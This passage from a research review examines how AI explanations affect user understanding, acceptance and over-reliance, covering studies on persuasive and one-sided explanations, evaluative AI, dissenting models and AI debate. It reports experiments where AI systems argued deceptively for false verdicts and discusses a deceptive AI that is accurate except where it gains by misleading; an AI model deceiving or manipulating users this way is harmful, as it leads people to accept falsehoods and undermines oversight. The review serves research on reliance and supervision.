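Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024) left the opposite gap in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, where they recorded acceptance but didn't test comprehension. Their protocol let users question a classifier about a beer's style, a basketball player's position or a thyroid diagnosis. Users could ask why the system had reached its conclusion, why it hadn't reached another, and what its terms meant, until they were ready to accept or reject the prediction.

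The researchers collected 60 dialogues, averaging about 14 moves and seven minutes each. Users asked for an explanation in 57 of them, and almost all users accepted the prediction in the end. Their acceptance can't show whether they had good reasons, because all three predictions in the study were correct. A user who accepted everything without reading would have looked ideal, and r is undefined because there were no wrong answers to reject.

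Some comments suggest that people were convinced without learning much. One person wrote that the basketball system "had the numbers, so I believed it from start to finish". Another had no knowledge of basketball but found the explanations convincing. A third said the system had gained some credibility with them but "did not teach me about how these predictions are actually computed". In testing, the basketball classifier had been right only 54% of the time. Others felt they had learned something, including a user of the beer system who reported a deeper understanding of how beers are classified.

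To measure r, researchers have to include wrong answers, and some newer studies do. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students each judged six AI answers, half of them wrong. They saw the reasoning of four language models as a debate transcript, as twelve separate attempts with a vote count, or as a graph. They understood the reasoning about equally well in each format, scoring 79% for the debate and 82% for the other two. However, 18 people are too few to rule out a real difference.

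Including so many wrong answers has a drawback, however. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), a report on a study in progress, also used an equal split of good and poor predictions, and warns that this may have changed how reliable people thought the model was, and therefore how much they relied on it. An r measured with an AI that is wrong half the time may not hold for one that is wrong once in fifty cases, when users have stopped looking for mistakes.

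### Knowing what an explanation leaves out

A user can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a way to measure this, using an AI that scored credit applicants. Some participants saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Others saw a curve of how the score would change if one feature changed. Each participant then answered ten questions about new applicants. They could work out only four of the answers from the explanation, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

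In earlier interviews, one person had reasoned that three features counted against the applicant, so he needed to increase them. The chart doesn't show this, because a feature can lower a score without a higher value raising it. Such mistakes were very common among the 316 people in the main study. Those who saw only the chart answered 68% of the answerable questions correctly but recognized 29% of the unanswerable ones. Those who also saw the curve recognized 16%.

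Other participants had first practiced with a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation and then showed them a different explanation that could answer it. They recognized 66% of the unanswerable questions about the chart and 61% of those about the curve. They also did better on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was the wrong response, so they had learned something about what the explanations meant and not just to choose "cannot tell" more often. They didn't find the explanations significantly easier to understand than the other participants did.

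The chatbot was not available during the test, so participants had to rely on what they had learned. *SimXAI* (2026) instead had 30 people work through questions about a diabetes dataset in conversation with two chatbots, and measured their accuracy and the number of turns they needed for each correct answer. This is a good way to test whether a chatbot helps people look things up, but a weaker test of what they would still know afterwards. Someone who later has to defend a decision to a patient or an applicant needs that lasting knowledge.

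Researchers can also talk with experts to check whether they interpret explanations correctly. Berman held a design workshop with orthopaedic surgeons on explanations from a system that supports decisions about spinal surgery. The workshop indicated that the surgeons could interpret the explanations correctly, and the surgeons found them informative.

### Better understanding with no more acceptance

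In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) measured comprehension and acceptance in the same people. Their 122 participants each read explanations for four recommendations: a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each explanation had six sentences, and only their order varied. One version ordered the sentences by a profile of what the participant had emphasized in earlier writing. Another used a different participant's profile, a third used the average profile, and in a fourth a language model chose the order from the participant's own profile. After reading, participants said whether they would accept the recommendation, then answered two questions about it from memory.

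| Order based on | Correct answers | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| Average profile | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| Language model's choice | 73.0% | 45.9% |

Participants understood the explanation clearly better in their own order than in any of the other orders. Acceptance did not differ reliably between orders, and if anything it was lowest for the participant's own. A designer who judged these explanations by acceptance would have had no reason to choose the version that people understood best.

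Self-ratings tracked understanding better here than in the other studies. After reading the sentences in their own order, 63% of participants agreed that they had understood the information, compared with 33% to 44% for the other versions. Ratings can therefore reflect real differences in understanding, but a researcher can't know whether they do without also testing comprehension.

The result is less direct evidence about AI explanations than it may seem from the numbers. The texts were not dialogues, and the questions were about practical details of the recommended activities, not how a system had chosen them. Acceptance also depended on taste, since a person can understand every detail of a concert and still not want to go.

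## What happens when explanations persuade

In Munduku and Negre's study, putting sentences in a better order improved people's understanding but not their acceptance. An explanation can instead make people accept more of an AI's answers without making them better at judging which ones are right. The risk is greatest with one-sided explanations, which give only the reasons in favor of the AI's answer.

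### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

Early experiments on AI advice seemed to show that explanations help people make more accurate decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in almost all of these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People will do better if they agree more often with an AI that is so much more accurate than they are, so the improvement could have come from blind agreement.

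Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words that supported the answer, and for the LSAT questions, it was a short argument.

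The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. With beer reviews, for instance, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw an explanation. But for beer reviews and LSAT questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the averages hid both effects.

Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of them wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. The explanation participants read was therefore a competent argument for whichever answer the AI had picked, and it had no connection with how the AI had chosen that answer.

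Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so participants learned to distrust it. Among participants whose comments the researchers analyzed, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the LSAT, which fits this explanation. But the researchers also attribute the small benefit of AI advice on book reviews to the AI making many of the same mistakes as people, which would make its mistakes harder to notice, so the exception remains partly unexplained.

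Bansal and colleagues end by asking designers to use explanations "to increase understanding rather than just to persuade".

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, replied that people over-rely on AI when checking its answers doesn't seem worth the effort. Checking an explanation often takes as much work as doing the task oneself. If the AI is usually right, accepting its answer unchecked saves a lot of work at a modest risk. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance only where they make checking an answer much easier than finding one.

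To test this, they asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, which measured 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Three further experiments varied the costs and benefits of checking:

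- Written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow, did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable. But a highlighted path has an unusual advantage as an explanation, because a path to a wrong exit has to visibly cross a wall somewhere. An argument for the wrong answer to an LSAT question has no such visible defect, and a skilled writer can make it look as good as an argument for the right one.

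Fok and Weld (2023) generalized this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. They compare cases where verification is possible to a class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, after the studies' results had appeared. The maze experiments are a stronger test because they varied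 the effort needed to check the answer directly.

Whether a reader can verify an explanation depends on the question as well as the format. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, a reader who looks only at the highlighted passage will miss that the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

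Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether the user can verify the answer with it. An argument that the AI constructed after reaching its answer can expose a mistake if the user can check it. They grant that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good at, and that developers need explanations for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model.

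Whether an argument informs or merely persuades depends partly on who is reading it, which complicates the preference for understanding over persuasion. In the anemia case, the AI argued that the patient's blood contained no blasts, which counts against leukemia. The doctor can check this in the lab report, and she knows enough about leukemia to judge how much it matters. The argument may therefore help her more than a faithful record of the software's processing would. The patient can find the same argument convincing but has no way to check it.

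### Language models and their reasons

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. To measure the effect of these reasons, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult questions each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered them, and half of its answers were wrong. ChatGPT had written explanations for both the right and the wrong answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

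| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance of right answers (a) rose from 0.67 to 0.78, and rejection of wrong answers (r) fell from 0.22 to 0.17. The values of r are very low because the researchers kept only questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the levels.

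Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask follow-up questions. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to ask one about 65% of Theta's wrong answers. With an explanation, this fell to 28%. This is a problem for dialogue protocols, which can correct a one-sided explanation only if the user keeps asking questions.

Links to sources worked better because they increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. These links were all genuine and most led to accurate information, which is not always true of chatbots' links. Participants who clicked them were right more often when Theta was wrong (37% compared with 24%), though people who click may be more careful in general. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked any.

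Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave its population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. So some readers noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the wrong answers.

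These explanations gave reasons why an answer was correct rather than describing how the AI had reached it, and users do not reliably notice the difference. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. One model, DeepSeek R1, produced the answers, and another, DeepSeek V3, wrote arguments for them afterwards. Participants nevertheless rated 83% of these arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning that R1 had written out before answering.

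The one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "persuasive but not informative". That is too strong, because acceptance rose much more for right answers than for wrong ones, and participants judged more of the answers correctly (58.3% instead of 53.8%). Each group had 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the rise for wrong answers amounts to about four judgments. Palod and colleagues extend their conclusion to R1's written reasoning, but people who saw it accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, almost the same share as people who saw no explanation.

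### Neutral wording can persuade too

A designer might hope to avoid persuasion with sober, factual explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how much tone matters. GPT-4o predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, or whether students would pass a course, and explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. A fourth group saw only the predictions. Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions.

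People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase for persuasive explanations was slightly less certain, and extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect. None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues note that this agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that older kinds of explanation, based on rules or lists of important features, often did not improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone did.

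The neutral explanations probably persuaded people because they were still one-sided. A list of reasons why a student will pass is a case for that prediction, even without persuasive phrases.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some recent results are more favorable. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers selected the questions so that 60% of ChatGPT-5's answers were right.

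| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group more accurate than the AI alone. If explanations worked only by making people more likely to agree with the AI, the share of wrong answers they corrected should have fallen.

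Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected answers, which suggests a copying error in one of them. Still, the advantage in accuracy is large.

On visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit. Participants who saw explanations by another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, corrected only 16% of its wrong answers, the lowest share in any group, although the differences were not statistically significant. A smaller study with 27 people measured the effects of the answer and the explanation separately. Participants solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. After also seeing an explanation, they solved 49% but were more confident.

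The verification account plausibly explains part of the difference between the tasks. A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question step by step against the question's text. To check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, she has to match each phrase with shapes in a grid, which may be no easier than solving the puzzle. But the account can't explain all of the difference, because Fok and Weld had classified the explanations in Bansal's LSAT experiment as unverifiable, and Cohen and colleagues used those same texts as their expert explanations. Perhaps ChatGPT-5's explanations showed more of the reasoning than the short expert arguments did.

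*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a smaller benefit in another experiment. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, and the researchers detected no loss in people's ability to override wrong advice. So explanations do not always increase over-reliance, but designers can't assume they will help people catch mistakes.

### Explanations meant to deceive

In all these experiments, the AI's mistakes were either honest or planted by researchers to imitate honest ones. An AI can also argue for a conclusion in order to mislead. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated the truth of 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. An AI then told them whether each statement was true, giving the wrong verdict about half the time, and they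 could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw supporting reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model.

For news headlines, wrong verdicts without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Most of the effect came from the verdicts alone, but adding deceptive reasons increased it considerably, by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points.

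Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because Danry and colleagues had not planned it in advance and honest explanations often have less room to change a rating. If someone already thinks a headline is probably false, an honest explanation can move her rating only a little further in that direction, while a deceptive one can move it most of the way across the scale.

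Some of the trivia questions may also have been faulty. In the paper's example, the explanation labelled deceptive correctly describes an aircraft's black box as bright orange, while the one labelled honest describes it as painted black. This item does not affect the results for headlines.

Neither knowledge nor reflective thinking reliably protected people from deceptive explanations. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

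Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the AI's explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its reasons would not establish the verdict even if they were true. For example, the AI supported a false headline about an event that an organization had supposedly announced, but its explanation described a different campaign. A reader can notice such a gap without knowing any facts about the case. A deceptive explanation with false premises and valid logic is harder to catch, because the reader has to check the premises elsewhere.

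The deceptive explanations came from a model that is now very old, and current models write much better arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

Many political questions have no correct answer against which to score people's final opinions, but researchers can still check whether the claims that changed those opinions were true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in total, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made.

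Hackenburg and colleagues found that additional training after a model's initial training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to argue by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring messages to each person or using larger models, which many people worry about. They worked by getting models to use large amounts of information strategically. Where they made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

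A company can optimize a model's explanations for persuasion without intending to deceive anyone. If it rewards the model whenever users come to agree, and nobody checks the claims, the explanations may become less accurate. One possible reason is that a model pushed to supply more and more supporting facts runs out of true ones. Herman's warning about selecting explanations by people's reactions also applies here.

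The experiments show that persuasiveness is a poor guide to accuracy, since the same changes to a model can raise one and lower the other. They do not show that people found the false claims more convincing than the true ones.

### Persuading people of the truth

Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that personal conversations with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The finding surprised many people because a common view holds that believers' psychological needs make them insensitive to evidence.

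*Just the Facts* (2026) investigated why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for the participant. It persisted even when they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. The only change that substantially weakened it was telling the AI to persuade without using factual evidence and arguments.

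Participants' beliefs also weakened more in conversations where the AI relied on factual arguments. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy did not explain the larger reductions. Participants' own accounts were consistent with this.

In these conversations, an AI meant only to inform changed people's minds about as effectively as one meant to persuade them, because both gave relevant facts. A designer who aims for understanding should therefore not expect users' opinions to stay the same, and need not count it as a failure when good evidence changes a user's mind. A single tailored message also changed minds, so dialogue wasn't necessary. Dialogue may be more important for finding out what a user hasn't understood than for changing what she believes.

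Disclosing the AI's purpose did not weaken the effect either, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to correct false beliefs openly. But a label disclosing an AI's persuasive aim may do just as little to protect users when the AI is wrong, a possibility the experiments on conspiracy beliefs did not test.

### Depending on the explainer

The results on conspiracy beliefs and on deceptive explanations are compatible. In both cases, people moved toward the position the AI argued for, and its reasons moved them further. They ended up closer to the truth in the first case and further from it in the second because the AI argued for the truth only in the first. The truth does have some advantage, since a conspiracy theory that the evidence clearly contradicts is easier to argue against honestly than to defend honestly. But an AI can invent evidence or be honestly mistaken about it.

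A short calculation shows how much depends on p, the share of the explainer's answers that are right. For questions with two possible answers,

accuracy = p · a + (1 − p) · r.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations without sources raised a by 11.0 percentage points and lowered r by 4.6. They therefore changed accuracy by 11.0 · p − 4.6 · (1 − p) points. If these effects stayed the same for AIs of different quality, the result would be:

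| Share of the AI's answers that are right (p) | Change in the user's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | −3.0 points |
| 29% | About 0 |
| 50% | +3.2 points |
| 90% | +9.4 points |

On average, one-sided explanations helped people even though half of Theta's answers were wrong, and they would help a great deal with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The objection to them is that they make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and catching those mistakes is often the reason for having a person check its answers. This trade-off is acceptable where wrongly accepting an answer does about as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. At p = 90%, the explanations would do more harm than good only if wrongly accepting an answer were more than about 21 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one. That isn't the case for a film recommendation, but it might be for a cancer diagnosis or a structural calculation.

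The calculation treats p as fixed, which is reasonable for an honest AI whose mistakes are accidental. A deceptive AI could be accurate on nearly every question and argue for a falsehood only where it, or whoever controls it, has something to gain. Its overall accuracy would be high, but p would be close to zero on those questions, so making it more persuasive would mislead more users. The fall in accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues measured suggests that optimizing an AI for persuasion can also lower p without any intention to deceive.

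Users can protect themselves by checking the facts an AI cites, and the arguments that changed beliefs about conspiracy theories consisted largely of such facts. But in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 61% of the participants never opened any of the sources, even though they were one click away.

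## Explanations that present both sides

If users won't look for the weak points in an AI's case, the system can show them the opposing case. Some designs list evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Others add a second model that disagrees with the first, or have two AI advocates argue in front of the user.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you bring up, but never gives you an answer. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, and three chose Bluster.

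Miller thinks that most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation, which answers "why A instead of B?", gives only reasons for the system's choice and against the alternatives, so he regards it as persuasion. He calls his own proposal evaluative AI, and illustrates it with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions:

1. The tool narrows down the options. Of seven possible diagnoses, it highlights three likely ones, but doesn't recommend any of them.
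2. The doctor chooses one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The tool shows the evidence on both sides. The lesion's color, its position on the back, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color count against it.
4. The doctor examines other diagnoses in the same way, or compares two of them.
5. She decides, using her own knowledge as well as the evidence.

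The evidence against the doctor's own idea is probably the most valuable part of a two-sided explanation. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

Miller intends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely enough to have time for them. He admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) turned the skin example into a working web application, but experiments with users are needed to settle whether they benefit.

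### Tests of evaluative AI

In the first controlled comparison, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Their system calculated how strongly each feature x of a house supported each price h:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, but only 15% of the others do. Excellent construction is then four times as common among high-priced houses as among the others. The logarithm of four is positive, so this feature is evidence for a high price. If the logarithm were negative, the feature would be evidence against a high price.

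Each participant judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them. The Brier score in the table measures the error in people's stated probabilities, so lower is better.

| What participants saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, but no prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
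| Evidence about all three prices, but no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points, whether or not people saw evidence about the other prices. Seeing that evidence let people compare the options, so they missed fewer of the model's right answers.

Adding up the evidence would still lead users to the model's recommendation, because the model predicts whichever price has the most evidence in total. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price was positive, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this chose medium, but the true price was high. If the model is wrong, showing evidence on every option can still amount to a one-sided case.

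Showing people evidence about all three prices, instead of a recommendation, raised their rejection of wrong predictions (r) from 0.26 to 0.47 and lowered their acceptance of right ones (a) from 0.82 to 0.76. If these effects stayed the same for a better model, the design would make people less accurate than a recommendation would once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. This estimate favors the design, because it assumes that everyone who rejects a wrong prediction then picks the right price from the two that remain.

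Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany saw 20 characteristics of a person and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median. The evaluative group could click one button for evidence in favor and another for evidence against. Their average Brier score was 0.230, the worst of the five groups, compared with 0.200 for people without any help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences were not statistically significant, and each participant judged only four people, so the ranking may be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that evaluative AI helped.

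Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI named about three characteristics on average, and those in the evaluative group named fewer than two. Kornowicz suspects that the evaluative group left some of the thinking to the AI, which Miller's design should prevent. But the task may not have suited the design. With only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so there are no further hypotheses to explore.

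Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy scores could miss. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some had no help, and others had an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the amount of evidence people needed before they said yes did. Signal detection theory, a method for separating people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes, measures this threshold as

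c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones she accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means she accepts themes more readily.

Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. A recommendation with tools for exploring alternative interpretations still lowered it by 0.21. The tools without a recommendation changed it by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. As in the house price study, leaving out the recommendation seems to matter more than adding material about the alternatives.

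Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and warn that a forensic analyst with a lower threshold might accuse more innocent people. But they estimated the baseline threshold at 1.16, where zero is neutral, so people started out very reluctant to say yes and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. A lower threshold would be harmful where a false accusation is much worse than a missed suspect, but it could be an improvement elsewhere. The design without a recommendation was also slower, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

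If the user has already made up her mind, a recommendation that contradicts her can serve as the opposing case. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested a decision-support tool for medical emergencies that showed the patient's information first and the AI's recommendation later. In 134 of 408 cases, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Several participants who saw a recommendation that contradicted their initial decision said it prompted them to reflect. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that users defer more to a model if they see its explanation before making their own diagnosis, and suggests asking for their diagnosis first.

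### A second model that disagrees

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, take the opposing argument from a different model. If two models, f and g, classify the same case x and f(x) ≠ g(x), the explanation of g's prediction is a dissenting explanation for f's prediction.

They tested the idea on hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The 178 participants each judged whether 20 reviews were genuine, with the help of a model that was wrong about eight of them. One group saw only the model's predictions. Another also saw highlighted words that supported each prediction. A third saw all of this plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. The last group saw highlighted words for and against each prediction, all from the first model.

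People who saw the dissenting explanation agreed with significantly fewer of the first model's mistakes than people who saw only the supporting one, and they were not significantly less accurate overall. They also agreed with fewer of those mistakes than the group that saw both kinds of words from a single model, so the benefit didn't come simply from seeing more information. Counterevidence may be less persuasive when it comes from a model whose own prediction contradicts it.

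The dissent seems mainly to have canceled the first model's influence. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, people who saw one explanation agreed with the model at 0.34. A separate group without AI agreed with it at 0.115, and people who saw dissenting explanations were close to that level. Accuracy without AI was 61%, and no form of help changed it significantly, partly because the first model was right about only 60% of these reviews and participants had little to gain from following it.

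The study also can't separate the effect of the second model's reasons from the effect of its disagreement. The two models disagreed on only 10% of the test reviews, and all 20 reviews in the study came from this group. Being told that "another model predicts" the opposite was therefore a sign that the review was hard to classify, whatever words the second model highlighted. One participant who saw both explanations wrote that most of the highlighted words weren't the ones that helped. A group that was told about the disagreement but saw no highlights would have shown how much the reasons added.

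This matters for the next step Reingold and colleagues propose, producing a dissenting model for cases where none exists. One method adds the case to the training data with the opposite label. With 320 training reviews, this reversed the prediction 91% of the time, and the resulting model was still 84% accurate overall. But if a system can produce dissent about nine reviews in ten, the dissent no longer indicates which reviews are doubtful. Users would have to rely on the reasons alone, and the study gives no evidence that they can judge them.

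### One model arguing both sides

A language model can argue for either side on request. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check claims written to fool fact-checkers. People without help were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read passages from Wikipedia and 74% for those who read ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true. The explanations were much quicker to read than the passages, but when an explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%.

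Another group saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. Seeing both significantly reduced over-reliance, but this group was no more accurate overall than the people who read the Wikipedia passages.

One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To refute it, ChatGPT argued that proposals for future missions show that more than one spacecraft has visited, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict "more than 13". A reader who sees both arguments can easily tell which is better. But this works only if the model argues worse for falsehoods than for truths, and a newer model might not make such obvious mistakes. The format also didn't allow rebuttals, so the reader had to find any weaknesses herself.

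### Two advocates and a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and can point out each other's mistakes, and a judge decides between them. Each is still trying to persuade the judge, but the hope is that maintaining a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single advocate that argues for an assigned answer, which is right about half the time.

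In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the advocates could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read. When the advocates were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single advocate. Dishonest single advocates deceived them 40% of the time. With AI advocates, debate had no advantage: judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing a single advocate. The AI systems of the time quoted less than half as much useful material as people did and often repeated themselves. They were also much worse at arguing for wrong answers, so a single AI advocate did less harm.

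It seems to have been important that the debaters could read a story the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that debate outperformed a single advocate when the debaters had this kind of advantage. Without it, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. This makes sense, because an opponent with access to the story can refute a lie by quoting a passage the judge could not have found herself. If she has the same information, the debaters can only help her reason about it.

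Two recent studies tested debate on people who may start with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI advisor. Carro and colleagues chose debate topics from scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed might read a debate about American policy toward them in the 1970s. This study used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters, which had no text hidden from the judges but probably had more information about the topics than the judges did.

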